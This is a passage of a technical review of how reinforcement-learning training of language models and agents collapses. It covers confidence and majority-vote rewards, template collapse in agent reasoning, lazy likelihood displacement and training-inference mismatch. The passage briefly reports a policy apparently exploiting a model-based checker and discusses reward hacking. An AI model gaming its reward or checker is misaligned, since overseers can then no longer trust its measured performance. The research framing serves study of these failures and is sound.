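A control experiment casts doubt on the early gains too. When Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16,000-token training responses, they added a run with random rewards. That run scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best certainty reward and 18.5% for rewards from real tests. On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, random rewards again did about as well as certainty rewards. The certainty scores may therefore have added little to the effect of training on the model's own output.

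Qwen3-4B is an exception. Trained with self-certainty as the reward, it solved 41.5% of the problems, compared with 34.6% when trained on real tests, and it kept the lead until the run ended at step 105. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two versions scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. This suggests that a certainty reward can work for a hundred steps on some models. However, the run had no random-reward control, and it stopped well before step 200, where the smaller model had its worst result, so it doesn't show whether the gain would last.

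Changing the settings mostly affected the speed of the decline. A light KL penalty slowed the shortening of responses. Making three passes over each batch instead of one reduced the token-entropy run's score to 8.3%. The run on real tests, which had a looser limit on each update, improved to 17.7%. Jin and colleagues also restarted ordinary training from the certainty-trained checkpoints, with mixed results.

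### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards of this type sharpen the model's existing preferences. Sharpening raises accuracy if the model's most likely answer is usually right, because the model gives that answer more often. If the most likely answer is wrong, sharpening removes the correct answers that the model would sometimes have given.

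Their main result concerns majority vote. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. The best policy under the vote reward, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy, gives that answer with probability

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update achieves only part of each increase. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability, p, converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update achieves at least some fixed share of the increase. Near the end, the combined probability of the other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. They sketch a similar argument for the entropy rewards, but it does not cover self-certainty.

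They checked the result by training on single mathematics problems. On four of them, the majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. In another test, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-entropy reward. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in its original top answer, whether or not it was correct.

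The theorem explains the early rise better than the later fall. If the majority answers never change, the model ends up solving exactly the problems where its first majority answer was correct, so a model whose majority is right on four problems in ten would level off at 40%. The collapsed models ended far below that. He et al. define collapse as the step at which the vote reward matches the true reward for fewer than 1% of responses. At that point, the model's responses agree with each other on almost every problem and are almost always wrong, even on problems where the original majority answer was correct. The majority answers must therefore have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

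Majority answers can also improve during training. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The trained model's average accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately could not have produced this gain. An update on one problem evidently changes the answers to others, an effect the theorem does not include.

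### What sets the turning point

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while benchmark accuracy fell.

They then compared seven models to see what determines when this happens. The last column shows each model's gain on AIME 2024 from a separate run with true answers.

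| Model | Collapse under majority vote | Gain from true answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | step 34 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | step 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | step 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | step 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | step 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | step 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | step 383 | 17.1 |

Models that trained longer before collapsing under majority-vote rewards also learned more when rewarded for matching true answers. He et al. take both as signs of a strong prior, meaning the model's confidence already tracks correctness on these problems. They propose using the collapse step to choose a model for ordinary training, since measuring it needs no answer key and took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full runs. The comparison covers seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, so the relationship could partly reflect differences between families.

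Tuning runs by He and colleagues suggest that both the prior and engineering choices affect when a model collapses, although they claim that only the prior does. The 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 20 steps when the trainer split each batch into single-problem updates, so that most updates used votes from an outdated policy. With one update per batch, it lasted for a full pass through the data. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with 8 or fewer stayed stable for the full pass. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across settings, so the prior seems to explain which models last longer under a given setup.

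Stability also depended on the amount of training data. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. In one run on 32 problems, almost all of the majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved slightly on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. The model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from the original policy, measured by KL divergence, as the model trained on 512.

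### Rewarding certainty more selectively

Averaging confidence over a whole response hides its uncertain parts. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the tokens of each response by self-certainty and rewarded one band at a time. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast gains followed by a large decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. This resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding that scoring a solution by its weakest step is safer than adding up the scores of all its steps.

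Their method, SIF, compares responses across several bands. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. Responses below a minimum length are excluded, which limits how much the model can gain by shortening its responses. The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF figures are from the end of training, while the figures for the other rewards are from each run's best checkpoint.

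| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Plain self-certainty was less safe than its best checkpoints suggest. In the Llama and Qwen3 runs, logged certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero. He et al. had found self-certainty to be one of the slowest rewards to degrade, so a reward's stability may depend on the setup.

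Surprisingly, SIF beat training on true answers with both Qwen models, though true answers still worked best on Llama. How the true-answer baseline was tuned may partly explain the Qwen results, and the random-reward results on code are a reason for caution about gains in Qwen models.

### A model that checks its own answers

One self-generated reward did not lead to collapse in He and colleagues' experiments. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After writing an expression, the model was prompted again to check the numbers and the result, and its verdict became the reward.

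He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 500 to 600 steps. Around step 200 the checker's verdicts became less accurate, which they interpret as the policy trying to exploit the checker. The verdicts then became more accurate again, while the true success rate kept rising. By the end of training, both models performed much better than versions trained on trajectory entropy.

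The likely reason is that checking an expression is much easier than finding one. To earn the reward honestly, the model must produce an expression that passes a calculation, and greater confidence in a wrong expression does not change what it evaluates to. But the checker is still a language model and can make mistakes. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and rose from above 60% to above 80%. A run of 600 steps is also too short to rule out a later collapse, since the most stable majority-vote settings lasted about 1,000.

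### From single responses to agents

All of these experiments train models on single-turn tasks, in which the model reads one problem and writes one response without acting in an environment or receiving replies. The accuracies and the training steps at which collapse occurred therefore can't be applied directly to agents that act over many turns.

The incentive carries over to agents, because an agent that repeats one predictable action has low entropy whether or not it makes progress. The slide agent's 35 identical review calls would probably earn a very high reward for low token entropy. Wang's agents fell into a similar loop when rewarded for predicting observations. But the agent that Wang rewarded for its stated confidence did not collapse, so confidence rewards do not always lead to this outcome.

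The early gains are less likely to carry over, because they depend on confidence tracking success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured this for a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop, using AUROC, the chance that a step from a successful attempt has higher stated confidence than a step from a failed one. AUROC started near 0.5, which is chance level, and rose to 0.68–0.85 after training on real outcomes. That training still requires checking whether the agent succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also finds that uncertainty early in a long task does not predict failure.

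Rewarding agreement between attempts has a similar weakness. Many agent tasks end in a changed file or database instead of a short answer, so a program can't easily count how many attempts agree. Rewarding consistent actions instead could reinforce repeated failures. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that agents' attempts remained moderately consistent even on tasks they never solved.

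## Reasoning that stops depending on the task

Many agents write reasoning before each action, but the reward usually depends only on what the actions achieve. During training, this reasoning can turn into stock phrases that would fit any task. The change is easy to miss because the phrases can still vary between attempts.

### The Echo Trap in four small environments

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found this pattern while training agents in WebShop and three smaller environments:

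- In Bandit, the agent makes one choice between two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. The safe option always pays 0.15. The risky one pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is worth more on average.
- In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box onto a target in a small grid and cannot pull it back. Solving the puzzle earns 10, and each move costs 0.1.
- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. Only a third of its moves go in the intended direction, and it earns 1 for reaching the goal.

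The experiments trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the small environments and a 3-billion-parameter one on WebShop, with 8 tasks and 16 attempts per task in each round. They used both GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares attempts with estimates from a second network, the critic.

On Bandit and Sokoban, agents trained with PPO or GRPO improved and then collapsed, though the PPO agents collapsed later. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, perhaps because random slips make outcomes hard for PPO's critic to predict. Both methods worked on WebShop.

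Before training, the Bandit agent made various guesses about what the two arms' names meant, for example that Dragon suggests patience and strength while Phoenix suggests speed. By step 150, it gave nearly identical versions of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and no longer gave a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training makes phrases that happened to earn reward more common in the model's output, and the model is then trained on that output.

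Rewarding results does little to keep an agent's reasoning tied to the task. In one Sokoban attempt, the agent wrote confused plans, including one to push the target, which is impossible. It still got the box into place, so training reinforced the plans along with the moves.

The Bandit phrases are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because an agent has little left to reason about once it has learned which option has the higher average reward. In the version that *RAGEN* illustrates, that option is Dragon, the risky one, so the stock phrase leads to the right choice.

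Wang and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the training logs, including the spread of rewards within a group and the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the model's parameters.

| Environment | Reward spread under PPO | Average reward under PPO | Gradient norm spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks around step 120 | Step 170 |
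| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |

The gradient spikes have been interpreted as the point where collapse becomes irreversible, but the logs alone are not enough to establish that. A drop in reward spread is also ambiguous, because the spread falls both when every attempt succeeds and when every attempt fails. On Frozen Lake, it dropped while the agent was performing near its best.

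Entropy was less consistent. *RAGEN* lists falling entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but entropy rose quickly or moved erratically when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban, and it fell steadily in the healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake. A developer who watched only for falling entropy could therefore have stopped the healthy run and let the collapsing ones continue.

### What StarPO-S changes

Wang and colleagues' basic training method, StarPO, trains on the total reward of a trajectory and works with either GRPO or PPO. The stabilized version, StarPO-S, makes four changes.

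The first is a filter. At each step, the trainer ranks the tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards and trains only on the top fraction, a quarter by default. This removes tasks where all attempts earned nearly the same reward. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping three-quarters of the data delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it throughout the run. The filter helped GRPO less.

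StarPO-S also uses a critic, which smooths the training signal by giving separate estimates for different points in an attempt. It drops the KL penalty to let the policy move further from the original model.

The last change is to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can push a token's probability. PPO normally sets the same limit in both directions. StarPO-S stops pushing once the probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%, for example from 10% to 12.8% or to 8%. The higher upper limit lets the model learn faster from successful attempts. In separate PPO tests, this change and the removal of the KL penalty each raised peak success and delayed collapse.

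The full method delayed collapse and improved results on Bandit, Sokoban and Frozen Lake. It made less difference on WebShop, where rewards within groups already varied a lot, so the filter had few uninformative tasks to remove.

The stabilized agents still solved only 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles and 21.8% of Frozen Lake games. A model that the same group trained to imitate a search program's solutions solved 74.6% and 23.0%, respectively. On Sokoban, the stabilized agents evidently avoided collapse without learning most of the task.

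Removing the KL penalty may not help other agents. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld runs, a light penalty kept entropy higher and led to better results. Removing the penalty may have helped the 0.5-billion-parameter model because that model had less initial ability to preserve.

### Why entropy can miss the change

*RAGEN-2*, a follow-up accepted for an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the problem more precisely. Entropy, as developers usually measure it, shows how much the model's text varies for the same input, but not whether the text changes when the input does. *RAGEN-2* uses the term "template collapse" for reasoning that still varies but no longer depends on the input.

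Let X be the input, including the history of the attempt so far, and Z the reasoning that the model writes. The variety of all the reasoning across inputs splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the average entropy of the reasoning for a single input. I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it.

Suppose an agent faces four equally common puzzles and always picks evenly among a few possible texts:

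| What the agent writes | Entropy for one puzzle | Entropy over all puzzles | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans specific to each puzzle | 0.69 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| The same two phrases for every puzzle | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same eight phrases for every puzzle | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |

The first two agents have the same entropy on any one puzzle, even though the second ignores which puzzle it was given. The third looks more varied than the first but is as uninformative as the second.

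Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it from the training batch. The model calculates how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every input in the batch. The estimate for one text is

log p(z | its own input) − log [average of p(z | x) over all inputs in the batch]

The trainer divides this by the text's length in tokens and averages over all the texts. In a simplified example with four inputs, a text has a probability of 0.08 under its own input and 0.01 under each of the other three. Its average probability across the four is 0.0275, so the difference in logarithms is 1.07. If the text had a probability of 0.08 under all four, the difference would be zero.

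A second version is easier to interpret. For each reasoning text, a program picks the input that makes the text most probable, and the score is the share of correct picks. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignores the input would score 1.56%, the same as guessing.

The researchers mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO for up to 400 rounds. Without a filter, mutual information fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the agents' formatting would not have reliably revealed the problem either, since some runs produced almost perfectly formatted output with low mutual information.

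Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, the rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for the best version of the mutual-information measure and −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information is therefore the better monitor, but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. That figure is also probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest from a family of related measures.

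A high score does not guarantee good reasoning. If an agent copied the puzzle into its notes and then wrote nonsense, the notes would still be easy to match to the puzzle. The measure can detect generic text, but a developer would need another way to check whether specific text is useful.

### Weak task signals and constant regularization

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to a change in what drives the training update. One part of the update, the task gradient, comes from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. Another part comes from regularization terms that do not depend on the rewards, such as the KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

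For an input x, the paper proves this limit on the task gradient:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E‖s‖²

Here Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for input x, and s is the direction of parameter change that makes an attempt more probable. If the rewards barely differ, the advantages are close to zero and the task gradient is weak.

Suppose the task gradient has a size of 1 and the regularization terms contribute 0.1, or about 9% of the two sizes combined. If the spread of rewards and the task gradient both shrink tenfold, regularization's share rises to 50%. Repeated updates like this could keep the agent's text varied and fluent without any pressure to make it fit the task.

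To check this, the researchers sorted inputs into six equal groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew from the lowest group to the highest, while the regularization gradient stayed about the same, which supports the account's first step. But the task gradient remained substantial even where the variance was close to zero and the rewards carried almost no useful information, so noise may be as harmful as regularization.

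The limit above assumes mean-only normalization. Under standard GRPO, which magnifies small reward differences, noise is the more likely problem.

The account also fits one of the two regularization terms better than the other. An entropy bonus can plausibly reduce mutual information because it rewards variety for each input separately. If the bonus raises the entropy for single inputs by 0.5 but the entropy over all inputs by only 0.3, mutual information falls by 0.2.

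It is harder to see why a KL penalty would have this effect. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same input, so it pulls the agent back towards reasoning that depends on the input if the reference model reasons that way. *RAGEN-2* itself proves that a policy close enough to the reference model has similar mutual information, but the bound is too loose to give useful numbers.

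Some of the paper's own training curves are also evidence against the claim that regularization causes the collapse. Mutual information fell in the unfiltered baseline but stayed stable in the runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a remedy. Neither kind of regularization raised mutual information much in the comparison of different settings, but that doesn't show that regularization caused the collapse.

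### Training on tasks whose rewards vary

*RAGEN-2*'s remedy is a more flexible version of the StarPO-S filter. The trainer ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%.

If eight tasks have variances of 5, 4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two account for 9 of the total of 10, so the trainer drops the other six. If the eight variances were equal, it would keep all eight tasks. A rule that always kept the top half would keep four in both cases. In one Sokoban run, the flexible filter kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight.

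The table shows the best success rate during training, before and after adding the filter. MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions. This version of Frozen Lake has only a 2% chance of a random move, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

| Model and method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
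| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

The filter improved 30 of the 40 combinations tested, left two unchanged and made eight worse. The largest gains came from a 3-billion-parameter model that can also read images. Its success rate on Frozen Lake rose from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with images. Most of the losses were below one percentage point. The filter also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in a timing test on Sokoban, because the trainer computed updates for fewer attempts.

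These are peak scores, so they do not show whether an agent kept its ability. The researchers checked for collapse in a separate set of Sokoban runs, defining it as success falling below 1% at any point. The unfiltered run collapsed after peaking at 17%, while the run with the variance filter reached 38% and did not collapse. Filters based on entropy, text length or total reward did not prevent collapse.

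The filter works best when some tasks have much more reward variance than others. In two Sokoban settings, the standard deviation of the tasks' reward variances was larger than their mean, and the filter raised success by 3.2 and 4.6 percentage points. In a Frozen Lake setting with GRPO, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, and success fell by 5 points. A developer can compute this ratio from a single batch before training, though three settings are not enough to establish a threshold.

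The variance must also come from real differences in how well the attempts went. In Frozen Lake, the filter's advantage remained at up to 50% randomness but disappeared at 80% to 100%, where luck decided most results. Differences in a shaping reward can cause the same problem if no attempt in the batch succeeds.

### Does generic reasoning cause the loss of ability?

Mutual information falls before success does, which suggests that generic reasoning might cause the collapse. But the same order would appear if weak reward differences damaged the reasoning first and the actions later, without one affecting the other.

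*RAGEN-2* offers a controlled experiment as direct causal evidence. The researchers trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks in every batch, ranked by reward variance:

| Tasks used for training | Success | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 |

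This is good evidence that reward variance affects both success and mutual information, but not that the change in reasoning caused the change in success. An agent trained on tasks whose rewards hardly differ has almost nothing to learn from, so it would do badly whatever happened to its reasoning.

Other runs separate the two outcomes. In one, the trainer kept every task but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each:

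| Sokoban training data | Success | Mutual-information measure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Tasks with high reward variance | 23.6% | 1.80 |
| All tasks, best and worst attempts only | 16.8% | 0.20 |

Selecting attempts raised success by almost four points while mutual information fell by three-quarters. In the separate Sokoban runs on collapse, the run that filtered by text length had the highest mutual information, 0.91, but its success peaked at 16% before it collapsed. The most successful run kept every task whose variance was at least a fifth of the highest in the batch, and it reached 45% success with the lowest mutual information, 0.36. An agent can evidently get better at Sokoban while its reasoning becomes more generic, at least by this measure.

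One result also challenges the explanation based on weak reward signals. An agent trained only on the half of the tasks with the lowest variance reached 29% success, compared with 17% for one trained on all the tasks, and did not collapse. The result comes from one run, but this agent should have done worst if the explanation were right.

The most direct test is to remove the reasoning altogether. In the earlier *RAGEN* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter agents with and without written reasoning:

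| Training and test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| Bandit, tested with misleading names | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban, tested with new grid symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |

Reasoning helped on Bandit, including in the version where the risky option has a safe-sounding name. It made almost no difference on ordinary Sokoban and may have hurt when the symbols changed. Losing useful reasoning could hardly have caused a large fall in success for these small Sokoban agents, because reasoning contributed so little to their success.

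The agents' reasoning also got shorter. Over 200 training steps, its average length fell from 307 to 90 tokens on Sokoban and from 66 to 18 on Bandit. In the Bandit version with misleading names, where the agent had more to work out, it fell only from 69 to 31. *RAGEN-2* found shorter reasoning in Sokoban runs both with and without the filter, so it is not in itself a sign of failure.

Larger models may depend more on the reasoning they write. Researchers could test this by giving a trained agent reasoning written for a different puzzle and checking whether its success falls. If it did not, the reasoning's loss of variety would be at most a symptom, and restoring that variety would not restore the agent's ability.

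## Collapse caused by the training update, not the reward

An agent can collapse even when its reward measures the task accurately, because the parameter updates computed from that reward can themselves damage the policy. A drop in performance alone is therefore not evidence of reward hacking.

Search agents, which answer factual questions by querying a search engine and reading the results, are a well-documented example. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four of them with GRPO. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the agents could not exploit bonuses for intermediate steps. All four collapsed within 300 training steps, and the reward fell to zero.

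### How failed answers drag down correct ones

Deng and colleagues blame an effect called lazy likelihood displacement, in which an update that should make correct attempts more probable leaves their probability unchanged or lowers it. They measure it by adding up the change in log-probability over everything the agent wrote in a correct attempt:

Δ = Σₜ [log π_new(yₜ) − log π_old(yₜ)]

where yₜ is the agent's text on turn t, given everything that came before it. Displacement occurs when Δ is negative or close to zero.

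The collapse happens because correct and failed attempts share many of the same steps. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Two of the successes and three of the failures open with the same sensible query. The update raises the query's probability twice and lowers it three times, so the query becomes less likely overall. By step 140, about 60% of one trained agent's failed attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt.

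Lowering the probability of a phrase in a failed text also tends to lower it in similar texts, because a network represents similar situations in similar ways. The effect is strongest when the model gave the failed text a low probability, because the update changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.8. Search results make this worse because the agent did not write them, and it gives lower probabilities to the tokens it writes after reading them.

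The process can feed itself. As the agent's text becomes less probable, failed attempts push harder, which lowers the probability of correct attempts further. In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail, this took three stages:

| Training steps | Probability of correct attempts | Reward | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 | Almost constant | Rises | Stable |
| 60–120 | Falls slowly | Rises | Stable |
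| After about 120 | Falls sharply | Starts to fall | Grow rapidly, then explode |

Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, but response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. Eventually the agent wrote random tokens.

Deng and colleagues tested single GRPO updates on a 3-billion-parameter agent at several points in training. They applied one update for one question at a time and restored the parameters after each. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct attempts less likely on more than half of the questions. Because nothing else changed between the measurements before and after each update, this is good evidence that displacement occurs, but it does not establish that displacement started the collapse.

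### A penalty for lost probability

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the training loss when an action becomes less probable. If dₖ is the fall in log-probability of token k, the penalty for an action is

Σₖ max(0, dₖ) if Σₖ dₖ > 0, and 0 otherwise

If two tokens fall by 0.5 and 0.2 and a third rises by 0.3, the action as a whole falls by 0.4 and the penalty is 0.7. If the third rises by 0.9 instead, the action becomes more probable and there is no penalty.

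Increasing the weight of the penalty, λ, kept one 3-billion-parameter agent stable for longer. Without the penalty, it collapsed around step 200. With λ at 0.01, it collapsed around step 220, and with λ at 0.2, it was still stable at step 500.

The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers on seven question sets, first for GRPO alone and then with the penalty. The last four sets need facts from more than one document. "Instruct" models were already trained to follow instructions.

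| Question set | Qwen2.5 3B Base | 3B Instruct | 7B Base | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 42.1 → 48.3 | 39.7 → 46.2 | 39.5 → 51.2 | 42.9 → 51.8 |
| TriviaQA | 58.3 → 63.3 | 56.5 → 62.7 | 56.0 → 67.2 | 62.3 → 67.6 |
| PopQA | 41.3 → 47.4 | 39.1 → 46.8 | 38.8 → 48.0 | 42.7 → 48.6 |
| HotpotQA | 29.7 → 45.2 | 33.1 → 44.3 | 32.6 → 48.6 | 38.6 → 49.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.4 → 44.3 | 31.0 → 44.7 | 29.7 → 46.9 | 34.6 → 49.0 |
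| Musique | 6.6 → 19.7 | 12.4 → 19.7 | 12.5 → 23.2 | 16.2 → 22.8 |
| Bamboogle | 12.8 → 39.5 | 23.2 → 44.4 | 36.0 → 50.8 | 40.0 → 49.2 |
| Average | 31.2 → 44.0 | 33.6 → 44.1 | 35.0 → 48.0 | 39.6 → 48.3 |

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoints, before collapse, of an earlier project called Search-R1. This favors GRPO, but different groups trained the two sets of agents, with slightly different settings. The 3B Base model needed a variant with a weaker penalty on changes to the final answer, to encourage more searching. With the plain penalty, it averaged 36.0%. Deng and colleagues report a relative gain of 45.2% for the variant, but the gain calculated from their averages is 41%.

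The penalty works, but this is limited evidence for the explanation because the penalty, like a KL penalty, restricts how far the policy can move and so might also prevent collapses with other causes. It also applies to every attempt with an advantage of zero, including those in groups where every attempt failed, so it protects some wrong answers as well as right ones.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

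Developers usually generate attempts with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate trainer, such as Megatron. Both programs load the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch.

GRPO's basic update assumes that the attempts come from the policy the trainer sees. If the trainer gives a token probability p and the engine gives it q, the engine picks that token q/p times as often as it should. The exact correction multiplies the token's part of the update by

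k = p/q

The average gap between the probabilities that the training and inference programs assign to a token is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the gap can reach 1.0 for a single token, which means that one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), the technical report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to one or a few such tokens in a sequence. The engine gave these tokens probabilities above 0.4, while the trainer's probabilities could be as low as 0.01. At that extreme, the engine picked a token over 40 times as often as the trainer would have. For the other tokens in the same sequence, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001. Sequences with the mismatched tokens became more common as entropy and gradients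 surged. Some fixes delayed the surge by only a few steps, and the developers then strictly filtered the affected data out of training.

The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can make the engine use one and the trainer the other, and this mismatch affects all the later layers.

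### Why the exact correction is unstable

Multiplying by k removes the bias in each token's probability, but k can be very large. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the engine gives it 0.01, k is 40, and that token can dominate the update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured both sets of probabilities in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Exact correction raised their bound on the variance of the update more than twentyfold.

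Most practical corrections therefore accept some bias:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | Caps k at a fixed value |
| IcePop | Ignores tokens whose k falls outside a fixed range |
| Sequence-level masking | Rejects whole responses whose combined ratio is too large |
| FP16 training | Uses a number format with finer rounding in both programs |
| Routing replay | Makes both programs use the same experts |

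Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap on k treats confident and unconfident tokens alike. They show that

k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^ε − 1)

where ε is the gap between the two programs in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)]. In their measurements, the typical size of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was, but its effect on k did. With ε at 0.1, k is 1.001 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 1.084 for one with a probability of 0.2. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects unconfident tokens, even when the programs disagree no more about them than about others.

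Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), limits ε instead, which is equivalent to capping k at 1 + λ(1 − p). With λ at 1, the cap would be 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. CIS had the highest average on five mathematics benchmarks for each of three mixture-of-experts models. When p is very close to 1, the margin between the cap and 1 is smaller than the precision of the stored probabilities, so CIS needs a lower limit on 1 − p. Without that limit, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

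All these token-level corrections adjust the probability of each token given the text before it, but not the probability of that earlier text. Once the engine has generated a token that has almost zero probability under the trainer's policy, every later token follows text that this policy would rarely produce. This may be why *LongCat-Next* needed to filter out data. *QaRL* (2026) describes a sequence-level correction that likewise rejects samples with very large weights.

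Mismatch can also result from training going wrong. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), it grows during training, and halving the learning rate at regular intervals limits it. Yu and colleagues' formula suggests one way this growth could happen. If lazy likelihood displacement makes the agent's text less probable, k moves further from 1 even though the two programs agree as well as before. Deng and colleagues regard mismatch as a rival explanation for the collapse of search agents, but mismatch and displacement could easily occur together.

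### Objective-level hacking in mixture-of-experts models

In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose another reason for the growing mismatch. They argue that giving some tokens too much or too little weight changes the goal of training, and that training then optimizes the model for the altered goal. They call this objective-level hacking. It is not reward hacking as defined here, because the reward is sound and the model does not exploit it.

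Let X be a token's contribution to the quantity that training maximizes, which depends mainly on its advantage. With attempts from the engine, training maximizes J + ΔJ instead of the intended J, where

ΔJ ≈ Σ Cov(X, q/p)

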